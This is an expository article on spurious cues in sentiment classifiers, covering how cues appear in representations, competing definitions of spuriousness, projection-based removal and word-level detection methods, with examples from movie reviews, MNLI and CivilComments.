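# Spurious cues in sentiment classifiers and their separation from the sentiment direction

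## Sentiment classifiers, hidden representations and spurious cues

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by whether they express a positive or a negative opinion. Developers build one from texts that people have labelled, often movie reviews, by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a very simple one on sentences from movie reviews. It counts the words in a sentence, multiplies each count by a weight for that word and adds up the results. A high total means "positive". Training rightly gave large positive weights to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but it also gave them to "animated" and "spielberg". It gave strong negative weights to "boring" and "failure", but also to "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts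 films. The weight for "seagal" was more negative than the weight for "failure".

These weights reflect patterns in the training data. Many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews, so his name is correlated with the positive label in the training sentences. But the name does not make a review positive, and replacing it with another director's would not change the opinion. A spurious cue, also called a "shortcut" or "spurious feature", is a property that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. Capital letters or a tag at the start of a text can also be spurious cues if they happen to correlate with the labels. Words such as "not" are harder to classify because they do change the opinion in many sentences, and causal definitions of spuriousness treat them separately.

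A spurious cue helps a classifier while new texts resemble the ones it was trained on, but it can cause errors when the cue no longer goes with the same sentiment. In Wang and Culotta's example, Spielberg makes a bad film and the classifier may mistake the hostile reviews for praise.

### How a text becomes a score

The word-counting classifier has one entry per word, so anyone can look up how it treats "spielberg". A neural network instead cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, using information from other tokens. The list for a token or a whole text at a given layer is called its representation, written h. It typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, and usually no single entry stands for Spielberg, so the effect of the name can't be looked up in the same way.

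The last step is a linear head, which turns the representation into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant. A score above zero means "positive". The word-counting classifier is the special case in which h is the list of word counts.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports linear classifiers that predict sentiment from a middle layer of Llama, Meta's family of language models, using only the last token's representation. Their accuracy was 90.1% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 92.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small trained readout on an unchanged Llama model did much better than prompting the same model for the sentiment.

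The formula also gives "direction" a precise meaning. A representation with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and w is an arrow in the same space. If an edit to the text moves the representation by a vector d, the score changes by w·d. For a given length of d, the size of this change is greatest when d points along w and zero when d is at right angles to it.

The sentiment direction is the direction along which positive and negative texts differ, and the cue direction is the one along which texts with and without the cue differ. If the cue is Spielberg's name, a crude estimate of the cue direction is the average representation of reviews that name him minus the average of those that do not. The claim that sentiment has anything like a single direction rests on empirical findings. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a direction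 that mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. Erasing it removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a set of movie-review sentences. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is motivated by the concern that one direction may leave out part of sentiment.

A toy example in which h has only two entries is enough to illustrate most of the ideas that follow. The first entry tracks how favourable the wording is, and the second tracks how strongly the text signals Spielberg. A mildly hostile review of a Spielberg film might have h = (−1, 3). A head with w = (2, 0) and b = 0 gives it a score of −2, which is correctly negative. A head with w = (2, 1) and the same b gives it a score of −2 + 3 = 1, and so classifies the review as positive.

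### The recurring datasets

Two of the datasets concern sentiment. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has about 67,000 training sentences from movie reviews, according to Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a collection of language-understanding tests. IMDB is the common name for Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, with 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. (Wang and Culotta also call their data "IMDB", but they used a different and smaller set of 10,662 sentences.)

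The other three datasets are included because researchers tested some methods only on them. MNLI is a language-inference dataset with about 393,000 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. CivilComments consists of online comments that people marked as toxic or not, with notes on which of eight demographic identities each comment mentions. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the *Bias in Bios* dataset from the web. It contains 397,340 short biographies from 28 occupations, and the task is to name the person's occupation from the rest of the text.

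### Training and measurement

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training data, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. That average is (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f is the classifier and the xᵢ are the n training texts with labels yᵢ. The formula does not distinguish cues that are reasons for a label from cues that only happen to occur with it. If nine in ten training reviews that name Spielberg are positive, a positive weight on his name will usually lower the average loss, so training assigns one.

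A probe is a second, simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's representations to predict a chosen property. If a probe can tell from h alone whether a review names Spielberg, and is right on 99% of reviews it has not seen, then h contains that information. But like other classifiers, a probe can rely on spurious cues, so one trained to detect Spielberg's name might be detecting mentions of dinosaurs instead. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which is not specifically about sentiment, reports that accurate probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the property they are trained to predict.

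The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, regardless of their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the toy case, the cue direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the head (2, 0) and about 0.45 with the head (2, 1).

Projecting out a direction removes the part of a representation that lies along it. For a representation h and a direction v of length 1, the result is h − (v·h)v. Projecting the cue direction (0, 1) out of (−1, 3) leaves (−1, 0). The head (2, 1) classified this review as positive before the projection, but now gives it a score of −2.

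Ordinary test data cannot expose a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue, because the cue predicts the label there too. Detecting it requires a shifted test set, in which the link between cue and label is absent or reversed, such as a set of reviews in which Spielberg's name is as common among the negative ones as among the positive. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, built such a test from SST-2. Singh trained two small language models on data in which 99% of the examples followed a pattern, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The robustness gap is accuracy where the cue agrees with the label minus accuracy where the link is absent. After 10,000 training examples, the Llama model scored 69.6% on sentences without the pattern and had a gap of 30.2 points, which means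 it scored 99.8% where the pattern held. In a separate run with 2,000 examples, its accuracy without the pattern was 49.0%, about chance.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group of test texts that share both a label and a cue value. Measuring it requires no new test data. For example, if 20 of 1,000 reviews are negative and mention Spielberg, and a classifier gets only 5 of those 20 right, its accuracy in that group is 25%, but the 15 mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

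Gaps can also be large on real data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) grouped MNLI pairs by label and by whether they contained a negation word such as "never", which often appears with the contradiction label in that dataset. Their ordinarily trained model was right on 82.5% of test pairs overall but only 65.7% in the worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so training accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

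### Encoded, used, removable

Three questions about a cue are easy to run together:

- Is the cue encoded in the representation, so that a probe can read it?
- Does the classifier use it, so that its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the text stays the same?
- Can anyone remove it without damaging sentiment?

The toy case shows that a classifier's representations can encode a cue that the classifier does not use. The heads (2, 0) and (2, 1) take the same representations as input. A probe can recover Spielberg's name from the second entry in both cases, but the name affects the score only with the head (2, 1). The probe cannot distinguish the two classifiers because it uses only the representations, not the head. The same thing can happen between layers of a deep network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation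 can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can read a property from a network's representations even when that property does not help with the network's task. They trained language inference networks only on MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' representations. For one of the networks, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. These were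 small, pre-transformer networks, but the logical point does not depend on the architecture.

A strong correlation between a cue and a label in the training data does not show that a model uses the cue either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that the odds of one MNLI label were about ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". When they edited out this pattern but kept the meaning, neither BERT nor RoBERTa met their criterion for relying on it.

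A cue can affect a classifier's predictions even when its direction is orthogonal to the sentiment direction. Singh also trained models on sentences that began with "Speaker 1:" if positive and "Speaker 2:" if negative. Probes could identify the prefix almost perfectly, and the cosine between the cue probe and the sentiment probe ended below 0.01. Singh treats this as the benign case, and it is more benign than the capitals, but the robustness gap was still 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma, Google's small model. A classifier that didn't use the prefix should perform about equally well with and without it, so these models were using it.

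Removing the cue can also weaken the sentiment signal if the estimated cue direction is slightly off. In the toy case, reviews that name Spielberg are mostly positive, so the estimated direction may include some sentiment and come out as (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting this direction out of a hostile review that never mentions him, h = (−1, 0), gives (−0.64, 0.48). The sentiment entry shrinks by more than a third, even though the review does not contain the cue.

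Some overlap may also come from the subject matter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sentiment and toxicity, whose directions may unavoidably overlap because toxic text is usually negative. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that removing a cue such as negation, which a reader needs to get the answer right, significantly hurts performance.

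Removing spurious cues has had mixed results. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a projection method called LEACE on BERT. It lowered ordinary accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points but raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 65.4%.

### Who bears the errors

When the cue is a mention of a person or group, the errors affect particular people. For example, a classifier gives a favourable review of a Seagal film a lower score because it names him. The stakes are higher in toxicity detection, because websites use these classifiers to decide which comments stay up. Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinarily trained BERT was right on 92.6% of CivilComments overall, but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa, which did better than BERT on their language-inference tests, did worse here, with 55.7% in its worst group. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifted datasets that includes CivilComments, had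 reported similar figures years earlier, 92.2% and 56.0%. In one classifier that *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) examined, the lowest accuracy of any group was 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people, which means it labelled more than half of them toxic.

An obvious way to remove a spurious cue is to delete the words that carry it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, with recruiting in mind, tried this on classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies. They removed first names and words such as "she" and "mr", which narrowed the gaps between how often the classifiers recognised women and men in the same occupation but did not close them. With the words left in, the classifiers tended to miss women in occupations with few women. For the neural network, the correlation between the recognition gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.82 before the deletions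 and 0.74 after them.

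## When a cue counts as spurious

Researchers have used "spurious" in incompatible senses for words that can be correlated with a label. They have applied it to both "she" and "not", although deleting "she" from a biography doesn't change the person's occupation, while deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the verdict. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did harm. A cue can pass one of these tests and fail another, so which cues need to be removed depends on the definition.

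### Any word that predicts the label

The broadest definition requires only counts. Ravuru and Srivastava call a property A spuriously correlated with a label Y if P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, if knowing the property changes the probability of the label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend a similar definition as a principle about language. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label on its own. With two equally common labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. Any word whose probability differs from 0.5 by more than chance is an artifact, including "amazing". A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and works out the opinion from the whole sentence. On this view, a classifier that relies on "amazing" has learned about reviewers' habits rather than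 about language.

To show how artifacts arise, they imagine someone drawing texts from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a text pairs the word with the negative label, that person throws it back with probability r. Of the texts that remain and contain the word, a share of 1/(2 − r) is positive, so r = 0.5 makes two-thirds of them positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share, but it does make the departure from 0.5 easier to detect. The test statistic is

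z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of texts with the word. A share of 0.55 gives z = 1 in 100 texts, which could easily be chance, and z = 10 in 10,000 texts, which could not. In a large dataset, then, very slight imbalances count as artifacts. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a language-inference dataset, the words it flagged included "for" and "to".

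If every predictive word is an artifact, sentiment words are artifacts too, and a classifier that ignores all of them has little evidence left to use. Gardner and colleagues partly agree. They write that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but that the word is a red herring if the goal is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

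Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlations between words and sentiment are not all alike. Suppose that "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

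Balancing single words doesn't remove every shortcut. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem returns with longer phrases, and a classifier can't learn sentiment from a dataset that is balanced for every combination of words.

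### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness by what would happen to the label if the word were different. Write Y(Xᵢ = x) for the label a text would have if its i-th word were x and the rest stayed the same. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns texts that have both the word and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if some other word that fits took its place:

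PN = p(Y(Xᵢ ≠ x) ≠ y | Xᵢ = x, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns texts that have neither. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label:

PS = p(Y(Xᵢ = x) = y | Xᵢ ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

Both depend on the surrounding text, so these formulas average over contexts.

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the training reviews that mention *Titanic* are positive. If we replace the title with another film's in 100 of these positive reviews, the opinion changes in only one, which had praised some other film by comparing it to *Titanic*, so PN is 0.01. If we insert the title into 100 negative reviews that don't mention *Titanic*, the opinion again changes in only one, so PS is also 0.01.

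Now suppose that "not" has a weaker correlation with sentiment, with 65% of the reviews containing it being negative. In 100 of these negative reviews, replacing the word (so that "not funny" becomes "very funny") turns 60 positive, so PN is 0.60. In 100 positive reviews without the word, inserting it turns 25 negative, so PS is 0.25. In the other 75, it lands in a phrase that doesn't determine the review's sentiment. "Titanic" therefore looks like better evidence of sentiment than "not" when judged by correlation, but worse when judged by necessity.

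Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is 0.99 for "Titanic" and 0.75 for "not". Both are spurious, but "Titanic" is irrelevant (low PN) and "not" is necessary (high PN). "Amazing" would also be somewhat spurious by this formula, since adding it does not make every review positive. They concede that context can change the effect of nearly any word, and suggest treating a cue as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high.

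They also estimated PN for three cues in language inference. They had a language model replace each cue, then labelled the new texts themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a punctuation mark. They used only 20 examples, but the gap between 0 and 0.7 is large enough that even sizable errors in the estimates would not close it.

### Where the correlation comes from

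Low necessity shows that a cue has little effect on the label, but it does not explain why the two are correlated. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms that can produce the correlation, using terms and graphs adapted from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). In the graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, Y is the label, and Z is a property, such as a film's genre, that leaves a cue in the text.

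- Label-generated feature: Y → Z → cue. The label itself brings the cue about. A review site might invite everyone who gives five stars to add a picture, so that their reviews end with "photo attached". Singh's capital letters are an artificial example, since the experimenter capitalised sentences because they were negative.
- Confounding: Y ← U → Z → cue. An unrecorded common cause U affects both the label and the property. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do. The audience then influences both the genre under review and the rating, and "zombie" predicts a bad review even if horror films are just as good.
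- Selection bias: Y → S ← Z → cue. Here S stands for getting into the dataset, and both the label and the property affect it. Suppose the dataset covers only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach this number but only excellent horror films do. In this dataset "zombie" predicts a good review.

The word "zombie" can therefore predict a positive review in one dataset and a negative review in another, depending on who wrote the reviews and which ones the collectors kept. Neither factor is related to the word's meaning.

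Label-generated features are harder to tell apart from legitimate ones. If a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes it down, "amazing" is an effect of the label just as "photo attached" is, so a causal diagram shows them in much the same way. The difference is that the site could stop asking for photos, while "amazing" would still express praise. Eisenstein argues more generally that word frequencies change from one domain to another but word meanings are mostly stable. The training method that Grunenwald and colleagues tested relies on such differences by discouraging the use of cues whose link to the label varies between training sets. They concluded that its success depended less on the mechanism than on whether the variation appeared in the training sets.

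### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues state a requirement for the classifier instead of a property of the data. The analyst first picks a property Z that should not matter. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and all else were equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from exceptions of probability zero. For example, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review should not change the prediction. Nothing in the formula establishes that the actor should not matter. That judgement has to come from someone who knows the task.

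Ordinary datasets do not contain the same review in both versions, so invariance can't be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about what an invariant classifier's predictions must look like in ordinary data. The answer depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label:

- If the label causes the text, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Among texts with the same label, the predictions are independent of the cue.
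- If the text causes the label, and confounding but not selection links the label to Z, then f(X) ⊥ Z. The predictions are independent of the cue across all texts together.
- If the text causes the label, and selection but not confounding links the label to Z, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This case also requires the association to be "purely spurious", which means that, given Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

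An invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that the cue Z does not affect. When the label causes the text, the reviewer's opinion shapes this part. This part correlates with the cue only because opinion does, so the correlation disappears among reviews with the same label.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 reviews that name Spielberg are positive, compared with 50 of 100 that don't. A classifier that ignores the name correctly labels 90% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones in both groups. It labels 74 of the Spielberg reviews positive (72 correctly and 2 wrongly) and 50 of the others. These rates should differ because the opinions do, and forcing them to be equal would cause more mistakes.

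When the text causes the label, as when annotators read texts and label them, a classifier's predictions should be independent of the cue across all texts rather than within each label. Suppose that 100 texts name Spielberg and 100 don't, and that half of each group is favourable. The texts that name him went to lenient annotators, who labelled the 50 favourable texts positive but also 20 of the 50 unfavourable ones. The other annotators made no mistakes. A classifier that goes by the wording predicts "positive" for 50 texts in each group, so its predictions are independent of the name. But among texts labelled positive, it predicts "positive" for only 50 of the 70 that name Spielberg and for all 50 of the others. Requiring equal rates within each label would penalise the classifier for not copying the annotators' leniency.

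A classifier can satisfy the right condition without being invariant, since prediction rates can match across groups while individual predictions still change with the cue. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a classifier more sensitive to the cue. This happened when Veitch and colleagues used a penalty to enforce f(X) ⊥ Z in classifiers that predicted a product's category from its reviews, a task in which the category influences the text.

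Researchers disagree about the causal direction between sentiment and text. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) go by which came first, and classify review sentiment as a label that causes the text. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause in his examples, but notes that the answer depends on whether one considers the writer or an annotator who has to read the text first. Datasets differ on this point, since IMDB's labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, whereas SST-2's come from crowd workers who read the sentences.

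Even a reviewer's own rating may come after the text, since some people describe their experience and weigh the pros and cons before settling on a score (Lyu and Jin, 2023, *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*). Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to sort existing reviews by which came first. They assumed the text came first if the rating was close to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this rule, 56% of Yelp reviews and 39% of app reviews were text-first. These figures are rough, because the rule comes from psychological research on how people remember experiences and nobody asked the reviewers which came first. But if the mixture is anything like this, no single independence condition is right for a whole dataset of reviews.

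### Negation, genre and the well-reviewed actor

The definitions differ most clearly on negation. Eisenstein describes a dataset in which positive reviews are evenly split between "is great" and "isn't disappointing", and negative reviews between "is disappointing" and "isn't great". No single word predicts the label, so the dataset has no artifacts as Gardner and colleagues define them. Yet changing "isn't" to "is" always reverses the opinion, and a classifier invariant to negation would be useless.

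Eisenstein also notes that many people want a classifier to attach sentiment to "great" but not to "isn't", and that neither correlation nor invariance justifies the distinction. Sufficiency probably justifies it in ordinary reviews, where adding "great" is more likely to determine the sentiment than adding "not".

Some words that identify a film's genre also convey opinion. "Zombie" mostly identifies the genre, but "terrifying" is also praise for a horror film and a complaint about a cartoon for toddlers. A classifier that is invariant to genre has to ignore words like "terrifying", even if they would help on every dataset. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is therefore not always the one that does best under the worst change in the association between genre and sentiment. The two are the same if the association is purely spurious and some further conditions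 hold. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether a classifier may use genre in a given application.

If an actor takes only good scripts, the actor's films get better reviews everywhere. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection introduces, and this one exists in the world. Bell and Wang point out that a non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so one predicts the other, although lighting a beach with floodlights would not change the tide. The actor's name is not spurious if the term means a cue that fails on new data, which Schwartz and Stanovsky list as a common usage, but it is spurious by the standard of necessity, because replacing the name doesn't change the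 opinion.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. A studio that wants to guess star ratings from short comments has good reason to use an actor's name when the comment is only "saw her new film last night". Schwartz and Stanovsky defend such defaults because people leave a great deal unsaid and an interpreter needs something to fall back on. But a sentiment classifier is supposed to report the opinion in the text, and this comment doesn't contain one, so for that task the name is spurious however reliable the correlation is. In Eisenstein's formulation, a review's sentiment should be invariant to the actors' identities, though not independent of them.

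### What each definition implies for removal

Removing every cue that is spurious under the single-word definition would require rebalancing the data until no word predicted the label. In a representation, it would mean erasing "amazing" along with "spielberg", and presumably much of the sentiment direction too. Counterfactual invariance requires only that the prediction stay the same when the name changes, so the representation can still encode the name as long as the classifier doesn't use it.

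If necessity is the standard, irrelevant cues can be removed, but the classifier has to keep necessary ones and learn how they combine with other words. Joshi and colleagues tested this on language inference rather than sentiment, using the language model RoBERTa-large. Their irrelevant cue was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the MNLI examples so that 90% of those were labeled neutral. Their necessary cue was word overlap between the two sentences.

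They first balanced the labels within each group, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", the choice of training group made little difference. For overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the groups require different skills. Recognising that someone who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold takes world knowledge, while many high-overlap pairs depend on a single synonym.

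The next experiment used INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear probe for the cue and projects out the direction it finds. After about 300 rounds, the probe could no longer detect overlap well, but accuracy also fell sharply on the most affected group, high-overlap pairs without entailment, whereas removing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly.

These two cues differ in form as well as necessity. One is a mark at the end of a sentence and the other is a relation between two whole sentences, which may be harder to remove cleanly for that reason alone. A synthetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues avoids this problem by using the same cue in both tasks, the presence of the symbol 2 in a sequence of ten. In the first task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the second, adding or removing a 2 also flipped the label. Weakening the correlation between cue and label,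 as balancing the data does, made the cue harder to read from a small network's representations in the first task, but it stayed easy to read in the second, where it was needed to predict the label.

Even an irrelevant cue can remain easy to extract from a model after debiasing. On MNLI, Joshi and colleagues scored how easily a probe could extract "!!", with higher scores meaning easier extraction. Balancing the data by dropping examples lowered the score from 47.6 to 10.2, but two other debiasing methods left it at 42.9 and 48.5.

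Necessity also affects how to test a classifier. For "Titanic", one can swap the title and check that the prediction stays the same. For "not", the prediction often should change, so the test has to keep the word and vary the rest of the text, which introduces new difficulties. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time in MNLI but only 56.2% in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS sentences also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of that drop may be unrelated to overlap.

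## Finding candidate cues in data and in trained classifiers

The definitions above apply to cues that someone has already named, such as Spielberg or "!!". A developer with 25,000 reviews usually has no list of cues, and the possibilities include tens of thousands of different words, as well as capitals, star ratings and punctuation habits. The simplest ways to draw up a shortlist need only the labelled texts. Others also need a trained classifier, a second dataset or a language model that can rewrite reviews.

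### Counting words

The simplest detector counts how often a word occurs with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava did this on IMDB with 5,000 reviews, half of them negative, and set 30% aside for checking. One of their tests was whether a review contained "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". Their published statistics imply roughly these counts for the 1,500 reviews they set aside:

| | Negative | Positive |
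|---|---|---|
| Contains one of the words | 173 | 32 |
| Contains none of them | 577 | 718 |

The odds of finding one of the words are 173 to 577 in a negative review and 32 to 718 in a positive one. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

OR = (173 × 718) / (577 × 32) ≈ 6.7

A value of 1 would mean no association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead compares how often the words and the label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

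PMI = log₂ [P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))]

Here the words and the negative label occur together in 11.5% of reviews, compared with an expected 6.8%, so PMI is about 0.76. When two labels are equally common, the maximum PMI is 1, which a word reaches if it occurs with only one of them.

A word that occurs in just two reviews, both negative, also reaches this maximum, so rare words need a significance test. But the test can only show that the association is real. The counts don't distinguish the four words in the table, which a sentiment classifier should use, from "seagal", which it shouldn't. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that "and" correlates more strongly with positive movie reviews than "excellent" does.

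Single-word counts also miss cues of several words. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) searches for these by fitting a grammar to the dataset and looking for phrase patterns that correlate with a label, but parsing takes too much computation to use the method on long sentence pairs.

### Matching similar sentences

Wang and Culotta estimate a word's effect by comparing sentences that are nearly the same apart from that word. They start with the words that have the largest weights in a word-counting classifier. For each sentence s that contains the word, they take up to five words on either side and search for the most similar context in a sentence without it, s*. They measure similarity by the cosine between representations from BERT, a pretrained language model. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two labels, which are 1 for positive and −1 for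 negative:

τ = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

For example, the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches the negative "it's rare to see a movie that", which adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". A positive sentence with "under the direction of spielberg" matches another positive one with "under the direction of kevin", which adds 0 for "spielberg".

Many words have no close match, and a poor match provides little information about the word. Wang and Culotta therefore use τ as only one input to a second classifier, which sorts words into spurious and genuine. Its other inputs include the similarity of the matches, the effect estimated from the five closest matches alone, the word's original weight, and the differences between the matched representations. People labelled a few hundred words to train it. For the movie reviews, they marked 90 words as spurious and 174 as genuine.

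They scored this word classifier by AUC, the probability that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

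These scores are respectable, since every candidate word strongly predicted a label. They also suggest that a developer can label words for one kind of review and reuse the word classifier on another. However, the classifier trained on Kindle reviews ranked "intelligent", a word that is usually a compliment, among the five words most likely to be spurious in movie reviews.

In the word classifier trained on movie reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8). Genuine words tended to have closer matches, perhaps because "refreshing" appears in stock phrases and "benigni" doesn't. But close matches don't make a word genuine, so the word classifier itself relies partly on a spurious cue.

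Wang and Culotta then removed the words it ranked as most likely to be spurious. The sentiment classifier's AUC rose by up to 20% on movie-review sentences in which a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, but fell by about 20% on sentences in which such words pointed to the right label. The second group was larger, so performance on the two groups combined declined.

### Several sentiment words in one sentence

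Matching can also underestimate the effect of genuine sentiment words. If someone replaces "excellent" in "this movie is excellent and marvelous", the sentence is still positive because of "marvelous", so the estimated effect of "excellent" is zero. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues grouped sentences from Kindle reviews by how many more positive than negative words they had, not counting the word under study. The average effect of a positive word was 0.547 when the sentence had equal numbers of other positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. For negative words, the size of the effect fell from 0.493 to 0.207. A method that treats words with small effects as spurious could therefore discard "excellent" because enthusiastic reviewers usually use other positive words with it.

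Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by necessity and sufficiency instead, the two probabilities that Joshi and colleagues used to define spuriousness. Neither can be observed directly, because the data don't include the label a sentence would have had without the word. To estimate them, Cheng and colleagues assume that, given the rest of the sentence, the word's presence is unrelated to the labels the sentence would have with and without it. They also assume monotonicity, which means that a given word can push the label in only one direction.

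Take a positive word and a fixed context. Let p₁ be the probability that the sentence is positive with the word, and p₀ the probability that it is positive without it. In principle there are four kinds of sentence: positive either way, negative either way, positive only with the word, and positive only without it. Monotonicity rules out the last kind. Since p₁ covers the first and third kinds and p₀ covers only the first, p₁ − p₀ is the share of sentences in which the word makes the difference. Necessity concerns only positive sentences that have the word, and sufficiency only negative sentences that lack it, so

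PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose that adding "excellent" to a bland sentence raises the probability of a positive label from 0.40 to 0.90. The effect is 0.50, the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.56 and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 0.83. In a sentence that already has "marvelous", adding "excellent" might raise the probability of a positive label from 0.90 to 0.98. The effect and PN both fall to 0.08, but PS is still 0.80, because "excellent" removes four-fifths of the remaining probability of a negative label. In this example, only PS corrects for the other sentiment words. Cheng and colleagues rank words by a weighted sum of PN and PS, and got their best results with equal weights.

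The monotonicity assumption is plausible for "excellent" but fails for "not", which makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation breaks this assumption, making the formulas inexact. The method is therefore less reliable for words such as "not", which a sentiment classifier needs to keep.

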